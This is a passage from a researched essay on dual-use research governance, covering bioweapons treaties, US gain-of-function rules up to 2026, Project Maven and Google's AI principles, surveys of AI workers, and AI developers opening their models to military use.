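Advisers who accepted the customer's goal and argued about how to achieve it did somewhat better. The Eastport Group, for example, argued against one giant program for the shield, and later designs were less centralised. A 1967 Jason study may be another example. In it, Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two colleagues asked whether tactical nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. Dyson later said that a chance remark by someone close to the government had alarmed them. They kept moral argument out of the report and showed that the weapons would gain little, while American bases would be badly exposed if the other side obtained some.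 The United States did not use the weapons, but nobody has shown that the study was the reason, and it is not clear that anyone in power was seriously considering their use.

The record probably understates what insiders achieved compared with protesters, because an official who drops a bad idea after a conversation with an insider may leave no trace of it, while even a failed protest leaves a petition in the archive. The record shows much more clearly that none of these scientists kept a say over how the military used a finished weapon. Oppenheimer, the only adviser with enough standing to contest policy year after year, lost his access when the government withdrew his clearance.

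George Kistiakowsky made explosive lenses for the first atomic bombs, served as Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser and worked on plans for the Vietnam barrier. Early in 1968, while the United States was still bombing North Vietnam, he cut his ties with the Pentagon in protest at the war. He spent his last years campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

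## Rules for dual-use research, from the Biological Weapons Convention to 2026

The physicists' limits depended on particular people and lapsed when those people gave in or lost access. Biologists and governments later wrote standing rules for research that might prevent an epidemic or start one. Some of these rules restrict work based on its purpose, and others based on the type of experiment. AI developers now use versions of both kinds.

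### The dual-use dilemma

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, gave an often-quoted definition of the dual-use dilemma. It arises when the same research could do good or harm and the researcher intends only the good. The danger comes from other people, who might steal the germs, copy the method from a journal or, if they run the researcher's own government, use the results for another purpose.

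Miller and Selgelid consider research meant for attack simply wrong, so it poses no dual-use dilemma. On their account, the Soviet scientists who reportedly bred plague to resist antibiotics faced no dilemma, but a laboratory that recreated the strain to look for a treatment would face one. Miller and Selgelid also distinguish military purposes from harmful ones. A drug company could release a germ to sell the cure, and an army could study how germs drift through the air to protect people from them.

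To decide whether research should go ahead, they suggest multiplying the probability of misuse by the harm it would do, then weighing the result against the expected benefits. They put little trust in the numbers, since attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Where possible, they prefer a third option, such as publishing a finding without the details needed to repeat it. The German Ethics Council preferred a precautionary approach, which puts the burden of proof on the scientists. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* supports the council's caution, on the ground that there is too little data to compare the risks and benefits of any single experiment convincingly.

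Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, added that the risk must be high enough to make it unclear whether the scientist may proceed. Without a condition like this, the term would cover nearly all knowledge. He also examined "scientific isolationism", roughly the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising how others will use it. One defence of that view is that scientists find things out and governments decide what to do with them. This defence works only if someone in government actually makes those decisions, and the same condition applies to an AI developer that leaves questions of use to its customer.

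Other critics object to the phrase "piece of research". According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, earlier policies tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies, for example through export controls, and attention moved to research itself only later. The older approach has some merit. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and tried to use both anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, but apparently killed no one with either. Access to the right papers was plainly not enough for the sect to succeed, though a government with large laboratories would have less trouble.

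### Drawing the line by purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The convention has no list of banned agents, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a warehouse full of it. Article I separately forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile ends.

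The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule. A water company may hold tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. The treaty also has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, but the ban covers more than the listed chemicals. The schedules did not yet include Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but it was still a banned weapon because of how the attackers meant to use it.

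A rule based on purpose therefore works well for new inventions, but someone has to establish the purpose. The chemical treaty has an international organisation with inspectors, but the biological treaty does not. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for the biological treaty until July 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and biodefence secrets.

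The word "protective" in Article I raises a further difficulty. As Miller and Selgelid point out, the treaty does not formally distinguish between civilian and military purposes, so it seems to let armed forces work with dangerous germs as long as the aim is protection.

### Mousepox and the seven experiments of concern

In 2001 Australian scientists reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had accidentally made a far deadlier mousepox virus. They had added a gene that helps regulate the immune system while trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control Australia's periodic mouse plagues. The altered virus killed both naturally resistant mice and vaccinated ones. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so a similar change might let smallpox defeat the only vaccine against it. The technique was in standard textbooks, though an attacker would also need smallpox virus, which officially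 exists in only two laboratories.

The journal published the mousepox paper in full. Later that year, anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five. *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' interest in the dilemma to these two events. In 2002 another team, funded by the Pentagon, reported building a live poliovirus from mail-order DNA. After an outcry over the mousepox and polio papers, a group of journal editors and scientists agreed in February 2003 that editors should have a paper changed, or refuse it, when the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit, but they had no rule for identifying such papers.

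A committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink offered one in 2004. The Fink report, formally *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven "experiments of concern", those that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
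4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species it infects;
6. help it evade diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted experts to review such work before it began, or at least before publication, but did not propose a ban. A list like this is easier to apply than a test of purpose because a reviewer can read the protocol without guessing at anyone's motives. But it works only for results that somebody expects. It might have flagged the mousepox paper before publication, but it probably wouldn't have flagged the experiment before it began, because the team was trying to make mice infertile.

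### The ferret studies, 2011–2012

Research on H5N1 avian influenza was the hardest test of these ideas. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier's team altered the virus and passed it repeatedly through ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Kawaoka's team made a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus. Both produced strains that spread to ferrets in neighbouring cages. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) described such experiments as the ones that made the problem clear in biology.

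The two papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In 2005 the board had cleared a paper on rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 20 million people, because it judged that the benefits far outweighed the risk of misuse. It was much more worried about the two new papers, and in December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the work. Health officials and scientists with a good reason would get the rest privately. This was nearly the same as the third option Miller and Selgelid had suggested four years earlier.

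Sharing the full details privately with people who had a good reason to see them proved unworkable, because no body existed to decide who qualified, and American export-control and freedom-of-information law made a private channel difficult. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six in favour of publishing Fouchier's.

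Some of the board's reasons were scientific. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and health officials had explained how knowing the mutations could help them watch for dangerous strains in birds. Another reason, unrelated to how dangerous the papers were, was that restricted publication had proved impractical. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the organisers had tilted the meeting towards publication. In any case, the board could rule only on the papers. The viruses already existed, and no one had reviewed the experiments for this kind of risk before they started.

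### American rules, 2012–2026

The US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. The board had defined the term as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment, much like Fink's, on 15 listed agents and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, made universities responsible for identifying such work.

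That October, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new properties) on influenza and two coronavirus diseases. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review panel in the health department. Critics argue in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that neither measure restricted much. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept funding work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the pause, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects and let almost all of them proceed. NIH officials denied that the Wuhan work met the definition of gain-of-function research. Even if they were right, the definition was inadequate, because it left the case in dispute for years.

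The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, said it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review. The day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff viewed the episode, wrote that the government had introduced the 2024 policy "and then quickly rescinded" it, but officials did not formally replace it until July 2026, more than a year after the order.

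The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits work with the outcomes it lists instead of requiring review. Six of the seven outcomes resemble items on the Fink committee's list. The seventh is recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, so work like the 1918 influenza study that the board cleared in 2005 would now almost certainly be ineligible for federal money. The policy also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

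The rules no longer list specific pathogens and can apply to any biological agent. The ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment falls short of that test but might still lead to one of those outcomes, a single independent body must review it, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. Lead researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under these rules. If a funded project comes under the ban, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

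Much depends on how officials interpret "significant". A footnote calls for weighing the possible medical benefit against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Drug developers routinely breed resistant microbes to learn how a treatment might fail, so a ban on conferring resistance can easily cover ordinary drug research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign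 collaboration*.

Agencies were due to issue guidance to institutions by mid-November. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December, and projects it had already paused stay paused until it does, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The prohibition covers only federally funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security, and that the rules mostly don't cover private research unless it involves certain listed agents. Congress would have to pass a law to change that.

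### When "defensive" work looks like an attack

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary states, and it broke the treaty almost from the start. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the institutes made real vaccines, which helped hide the weapons work. The wider Soviet programme could reportedly make 4,500 tonnes of anthrax a year. When a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed tainted meat, and this remained the government's account until 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors.

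Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after he emigrated that he had believed the Americans were also secretly running an offensive biological weapons programme. He gave up that belief only after touring American sites in December 1991. Until then he could regard the Soviet Union's own enormous programme as protection for his country.

The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but in September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed secret biodefence projects that would have alarmed a suspicious rival. In Project Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000, a contractor built copies of a Soviet bomblet for scattering bacteria, filled them with harmless substitutes and tested how they would fall in a wind tunnel. Some government lawyers thought this was lawful because the purpose was defensive. Other officials answered that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb", and their view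 has some support in the text of Article I, which bans delivery devices in a separate clause that does not mention protection. Project Jefferson set out to reproduce a vaccine-resistant anthrax that Russian scientists had already described in a journal. Officials planned to make a gram or less, but a gram of suitably dried spores could infect thousands of people.

The disclosures came two months after the United States had rejected the inspection protocol. They are better evidence of how hard it is for an outsider to tell defensive work from offensive work than of bad faith. Three years later George Korch, deputy director of a new American biodefence centre, summarised part of its threat-assessment work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", seven steps that an offensive programme would also have to take.

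Miller and Selgelid looked for signs that could distinguish offensive research from defensive research. Large quantities suggest an offensive purpose, though small quantities of germs prove little. Defensive research should produce vaccines, and its sponsors should be readier to share results and accept inspection. Even openness is an unreliable sign, since American censors held back research on penicillin during the Second World War to keep the drug from Germany. The historian Susan Wright proposed a stricter test, that nobody should create a new pathogen for defence without evidence that an enemy threatens to use one. Her test would rule out a good deal of speculative work, but a government could usually cite secret intelligence as evidence.

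### What carries over to AI models

Most red lines in AI contracts resemble the general purpose criterion. A ban on mass domestic surveillance, for instance, covers methods that no one has invented yet, but enforcing it requires someone who can see what the customer is doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors to check compliance. A usage policy for a classified deployment is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated for about two decades. Defensive intent is also hard to verify in AI work, as it is in biology. A rival who learns that an agency is using a model to search for software flaws cannot easily tell whether the agency means to repair them.

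Reviewing experiments one at a time carries over to AI much less well. A pathogen experiment has a protocol, a budget, a named person in charge and a point before it starts when a board can reject it. Individual uses of a general-purpose model have none of these. The model may answer millions of requests a day, and a board that takes 90 days over each proposal could not review even a tiny fraction of them. Approving the model as a whole doesn't solve the problem, since that would approve every use at once.

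The 2026 policy applies when someone proposes to make a dangerous agent that software has designed, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, even on new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. For AI, it calls only for an interagency group to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists had called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening follows the older approach of controlling materials, which makes sense for biology because a design is harmless until someone builds it. Surveillance and target selection have no comparable step to control, because the model's output may be all the customer needs.

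*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, by Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, proposes extending the life-science framework, with its attention to specified categories of serious harm, to language models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, proposes reviewing capabilities instead of experiments. Developers would test a model for particular dangerous skills and add safeguards if it had them. This is the nearest equivalent of Fink's list, and it suits skills that hardly anyone should have. It is less useful for skills such as summarising drone reports, which are harmful only when certain people use them or at certain times.

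Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed controlling how people use a model after its release. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, decides who may use it and for what, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. A journal cannot do any of this once it has printed a paper. But the proposal depends on the developer seeing users' requests, and in a classified deployment the developer often cannot.

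## Google, Project Maven and the first company limits, 2017–2023

A company can also set limits by turning work down. Thousands of Google staff opposed the company's Pentagon contract for Project Maven, and in 2018 Google declined to renew it and published a list of AI uses it would refuse. Maven continued without Google and grew into a major American targeting system. People still cite the case when they argue about whether refusing work achieves anything.

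### Finding objects in drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017 to get machine learning into military intelligence quickly. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he gave the team the narrow first task of helping analysts with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of what a single drone recorded. Much of the job was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

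To automate the counting, people first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand. Engineers used these to train neural networks, which learn to associate patterns of pixels with labels such as "truck". The images had to cover many altitudes, camera angles and resolutions, because a network trained on one kind of view often fails on another. On new video, such a network typically draws a box around each object it detects and adds a label and a confidence score. The analyst decides what the object means. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, about six months after the project received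 funding.

Military planners commonly divide an attack into six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, strike, and assess the damage. In 2017 Maven automated part of the finding and a little of the tracking. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", and outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake. But Allen pointed out that drone footage can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. People still had to make several decisions between Maven marking an object on a screen and a missile being fired, but the marks were useful partly because some would lead to strikes.

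Google won its share of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, on terms that kept Google's name out of the press. It later understated its role, telling staff that it was providing only open-source software, which the military could have used anyway. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) described an internal timeline in which Google engineers refined the product and its user interface with the military, visited drone analysts at an air base in California and considered how to take on harder tasks. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. According to the emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and the programme's budget was expected to be $250 million a year.

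### The staff letter and Google's decision

Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018 and reached the press in March. Greene assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. More than 3,000 employees replied in an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which South Asia Citizens Wire reprinted as *Our employer shouldn't be in the business of war* (2018). They argued that the military could easily use the software to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it. They asked Pichai to cancel the project at once and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

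Some of their arguments were commercial. They thought Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, and that it was no less risky for Google just because Microsoft and Amazon were also involved. Executives had also worried about publicity. When Google won the contract, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues that military AI would be "red meat to the media".

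Gizmodo (2018) reported that by mid-May the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees were resigning. Some of those leaving objected to any military work. Others thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to deaths, or complained that executives had stopped listening. On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to The Intercept (2018), Google did not promise to forgo other military AI contracts. The signatories did not get an immediate cancellation or a ban on warfare technology, but they had made a very large company give up work it expected to grow.

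### What the 2018 principles refused and allowed

Pichai published Google's AI Principles a week later. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of its sale, but the new principles covered the whole company. Google said it would not design or deploy AI for:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
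- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

It also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

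The weapons rule was the clearest of the four. It would plainly exclude software for guiding a missile, but it is unclear whether it would have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that Maven's principal purpose was to help analysts watch video, and its staff could have replied that the analysts were looking for people to attack. The surveillance rule didn't specify which norms applied, and governments disagree about what they are. Under the rule on overall harm, Google promised to weigh risks and benefits but excluded nothing in advance.

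Google also promised to consider how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether others could supply it, and whether Google was selling a general-purpose tool or a custom one. These are sensible questions, but they favour selling a general-purpose product to a customer who decides later how to use it. Google's own reviewers applied the rules, no outsider could check their decisions, and the company could change the text at any time. It removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025.

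The principles affected at least one large contract. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security clearances, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Because it lacked those clearances, it was probably giving up less than the contract's full value. In December 2022 it won a place on JEDI's successor, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

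### Microsoft and Amazon keep their defence work

Microsoft's staff also published a letter against bidding for JEDI, quoting a Pentagon official who had said the programme was about "increasing the lethality of our department". Brad Smith, the company's president, defended the bid on the grounds that the people who defend the country deserve the industry's support, and that a company that takes part can influence how the military uses new technology. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon.

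In February 2019 other Microsoft employees objected to a contract for augmented-reality headsets that would help soldiers fight. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The protest had no visible effect on the programme, though the headsets later had serious problems, partly because they gave soldiers headaches and nausea.

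Amazon's staff mostly protested against the company's sales of facial recognition to the police and of cloud services used in immigration enforcement. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, kept the defence work and said the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

Google's managers probably gave way because they had more to lose than Microsoft's. They had encouraged staff to debate company decisions, they had concealed this one, and they depended on a few AI researchers whom rivals were eager to hire. Microsoft had sold openly to the armed forces for decades, so fewer of its employees could have felt that it had broken a promise to them.

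### What Maven became

In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another technology company would take over Google's software work on Project Maven. The Intercept (2019), which obtained his email, reported that the new contractor would run some of Maven's workloads on Google's ordinary cloud service, so Google would still supply some of the project's computing. Google's ethics reviewers had approved this arrangement.

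Walker did not name the company. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Maven's platform. Later accounts, such as The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, usually say that it took over Maven, which leaves out other suppliers. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's summary of Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project, Maven also deployed Amazon and Microsoft algorithms in wars.

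Maven's purpose also expanded. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, displays possible targets and helps staff pass them to the units that will strike. Maven became a permanent budget programme in late 2023. The Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised its ceiling to about $1.3 billion. American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and reportedly in the 2026 war with Iran. The signatories of 2018 had predicted that the software would end up assisting attacks.

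Maven also became harder for outsiders to follow. Lawfare noted in a review of Manson's book that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since soon after the controversy. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that publicity made the Pentagon more secretive.

### Does refusal change anything?

Critics of Google's decision argue that if one supplier refuses, another will do the same work, so the military gets the same system and the first supplier only loses the money. Refusing could also make things worse, because the companies left to do the work may care less about how the military uses the system. Maven fits this argument well, since the Pentagon got its system and a company enthusiastic about military work ended up running it.

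Defenders of refusals reply that replacing a supplier takes time, which may be true, but there is no public measure of any delay to Maven. Google gave nine months' notice and finished its contract, and the Pentagon had added $100 million to the project's budget in April 2018. Any delay was probably short, and nobody seems to have used it to agree on rules for targeting software.

A company's refusal may also make a military pay more or get a worse product, because it leaves fewer good suppliers. This depends on how many others can do the job. Gregory Breit had to persuade only a few journal editors in 1940, but by 2018 many companies could detect objects in images, and much of the research and code was public. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models today, so a refusal should have more effect, but only if the others also turn down the work. It is also far from obvious that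 anyone should want a military to have worse software, since a less accurate detector might lead to more strikes on the wrong people.

The case for an effect on norms is somewhat better. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board, which had started work on them after the Maven protest. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, treated this as part of an effort to improve relations with the technology industry. The Pentagon might have written such principles without the protest, and Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years.

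A refusal can also show managers that employees are willing to act, which may affect the next contract. Google's withdrawal from JEDI four months after the decision on Maven is the best evidence for this.

The replacement argument concerns only the outcome, and some people refuse for other reasons. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos without expecting to stop the bomb, and Google's signatories wrote that they could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for their technology. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part has a reason to leave even if someone else will do the work. But leaving for that reason doesn't protect anyone from the weapon, and it doesn't address the democratic case for letting elected governments make such choices. On the evidence from Maven, a single company's refusal had little influence on whether the military got a tool that several others could build, but more on who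 built it and perhaps on what rules the Pentagon felt obliged to announce.

### What AI workers said about military work, 2019–2021

Two surveys from the years after the protest at Google found that AI experts' views of the military were more mixed than the protest had suggested, rather than hostile in general.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. They chose two of three kinds of work at random for each person and asked whether that person supported or opposed researchers in the country where that person worked developing each one for that country's military or intelligence agencies. The survey's definition of lethal autonomous weapons was close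 to the Pentagon's.

| Work | Average answer (−2 strongly oppose, +2 strongly support) | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | +0.5 | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract, which about 59% supported and 9% opposed. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own employer took up lethal autonomous weapons. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it. Only about a dozen people resigned over Maven, though nearly 4,000 had signed the letter. However, Maven was much less extreme than the weapons in the question.

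Aiken and colleagues got more favourable answers in a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between March and May 2020, they wrote to about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and 160 replied. They asked whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive about working on an AI project" paid for by the Pentagon. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. CSET noted in a later article that only 7% felt extremely negative.

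They also ran an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86%) were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 (42%) who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. With groups this small, the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

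The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Most of the people Zhang and colleagues reached worked in universities, many of them outside the United States, and the strongest opposition was to weapons that fire by themselves. In the Georgetown survey, Aiken and colleagues asked employees of American companies about Pentagon projects in general. In both surveys, the answers depended heavily on what the military would use the work for. The Georgetown survey's 4% response rate is a serious weakness, because people with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply.

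RAND, a think tank, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021 and found a similar pattern, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Most were comfortable with many military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's comparison of the two studies. RAND's response rate was even lower, at about 1%.

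All three surveys took place before ChatGPT, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before frontier developers began supplying the Pentagon with general-purpose models. There appears to be no newer survey of AI researchers or engineers with comparable questions, so nobody can say with much confidence what most of them think today.

### Why staff had less leverage by 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, or about one employee in two hundred. Roughly one in twenty had signed the Maven letter in 2018, when the workforce was less than half as large.

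Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff what had changed. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven (and who shares the reporter's surname), said that layoffs had made workers less secure and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. A threat to resign carries less weight with a manager who is already cutting jobs. Organising had also become harder. She said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which employees had used to find others who agreed with them. A Google DeepMind researcher told the reporter that many colleagues did not know about the new contract because management had never clearly announced it. Employees also had reason to be careful because Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract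 with the Israeli government.

Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it gave up a small contract and the Pentagon did not punish it. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had not accepted them, and was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work. Google's managers could tell staff that a refusal would endanger much more than one contract, and that the Pentagon would still have other suppliers.

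Objections inside Google could still influence its decisions after it deleted its public pledge on weapons in 2025. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, after advancing in the competition. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing records that Bloomberg had reviewed, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

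## How developers opened their models to military use, 2024–2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI still banned military use of its models, Google still pledged not to build weapons, and Meta's licence barred armed forces from using its Llama models. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had Pentagon contracts, and Meta was supplying Llama to arms manufacturers. The companies loosened their rules gradually, through small edits, and most eventually justified this by saying that democracies had to stay ahead of their rivals.

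### OpenAI drops its ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as its example. OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the reference to the military, but The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the change. OpenAI said it had rewritten the policy to make its rules clearer and easier to read.

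OpenAI's more specific reason was that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson told Verdict that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work. The complaint is fair, because a blanket ban makes no distinction between a tool for patching software and one for aiming artillery. But OpenAI could have solved the problem with an exception for cyber defence. Instead, it chose to permit all military uses that did not count as harm or weapons.

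Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about AI hazards with OpenAI researchers, thought the new text put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, expected the narrower word "weapons" to allow use in command systems and other infrastructure that weapons rely on. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that nobody, "including by the military", could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. Less than a year later, the company signed a deal that was hard to reconcile with that reply.

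### Anthropic's exceptions and the route through Palantir

Anthropic kept its general usage policy and wrote exceptions to it. In June 2024 it announced that "carefully selected government agencies" could use its Claude models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Its bans on disinformation, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. The exceptions covered only models at the second-lowest of Anthropic's risk levels.

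Anthropic made a smaller change than OpenAI, because it named the permitted purpose and chose the customers. Still, it picked the examples that were easiest to accept. A warning that a neighbour's tanks are moving gives diplomats time to act, but also helps a commander who would rather strike first.

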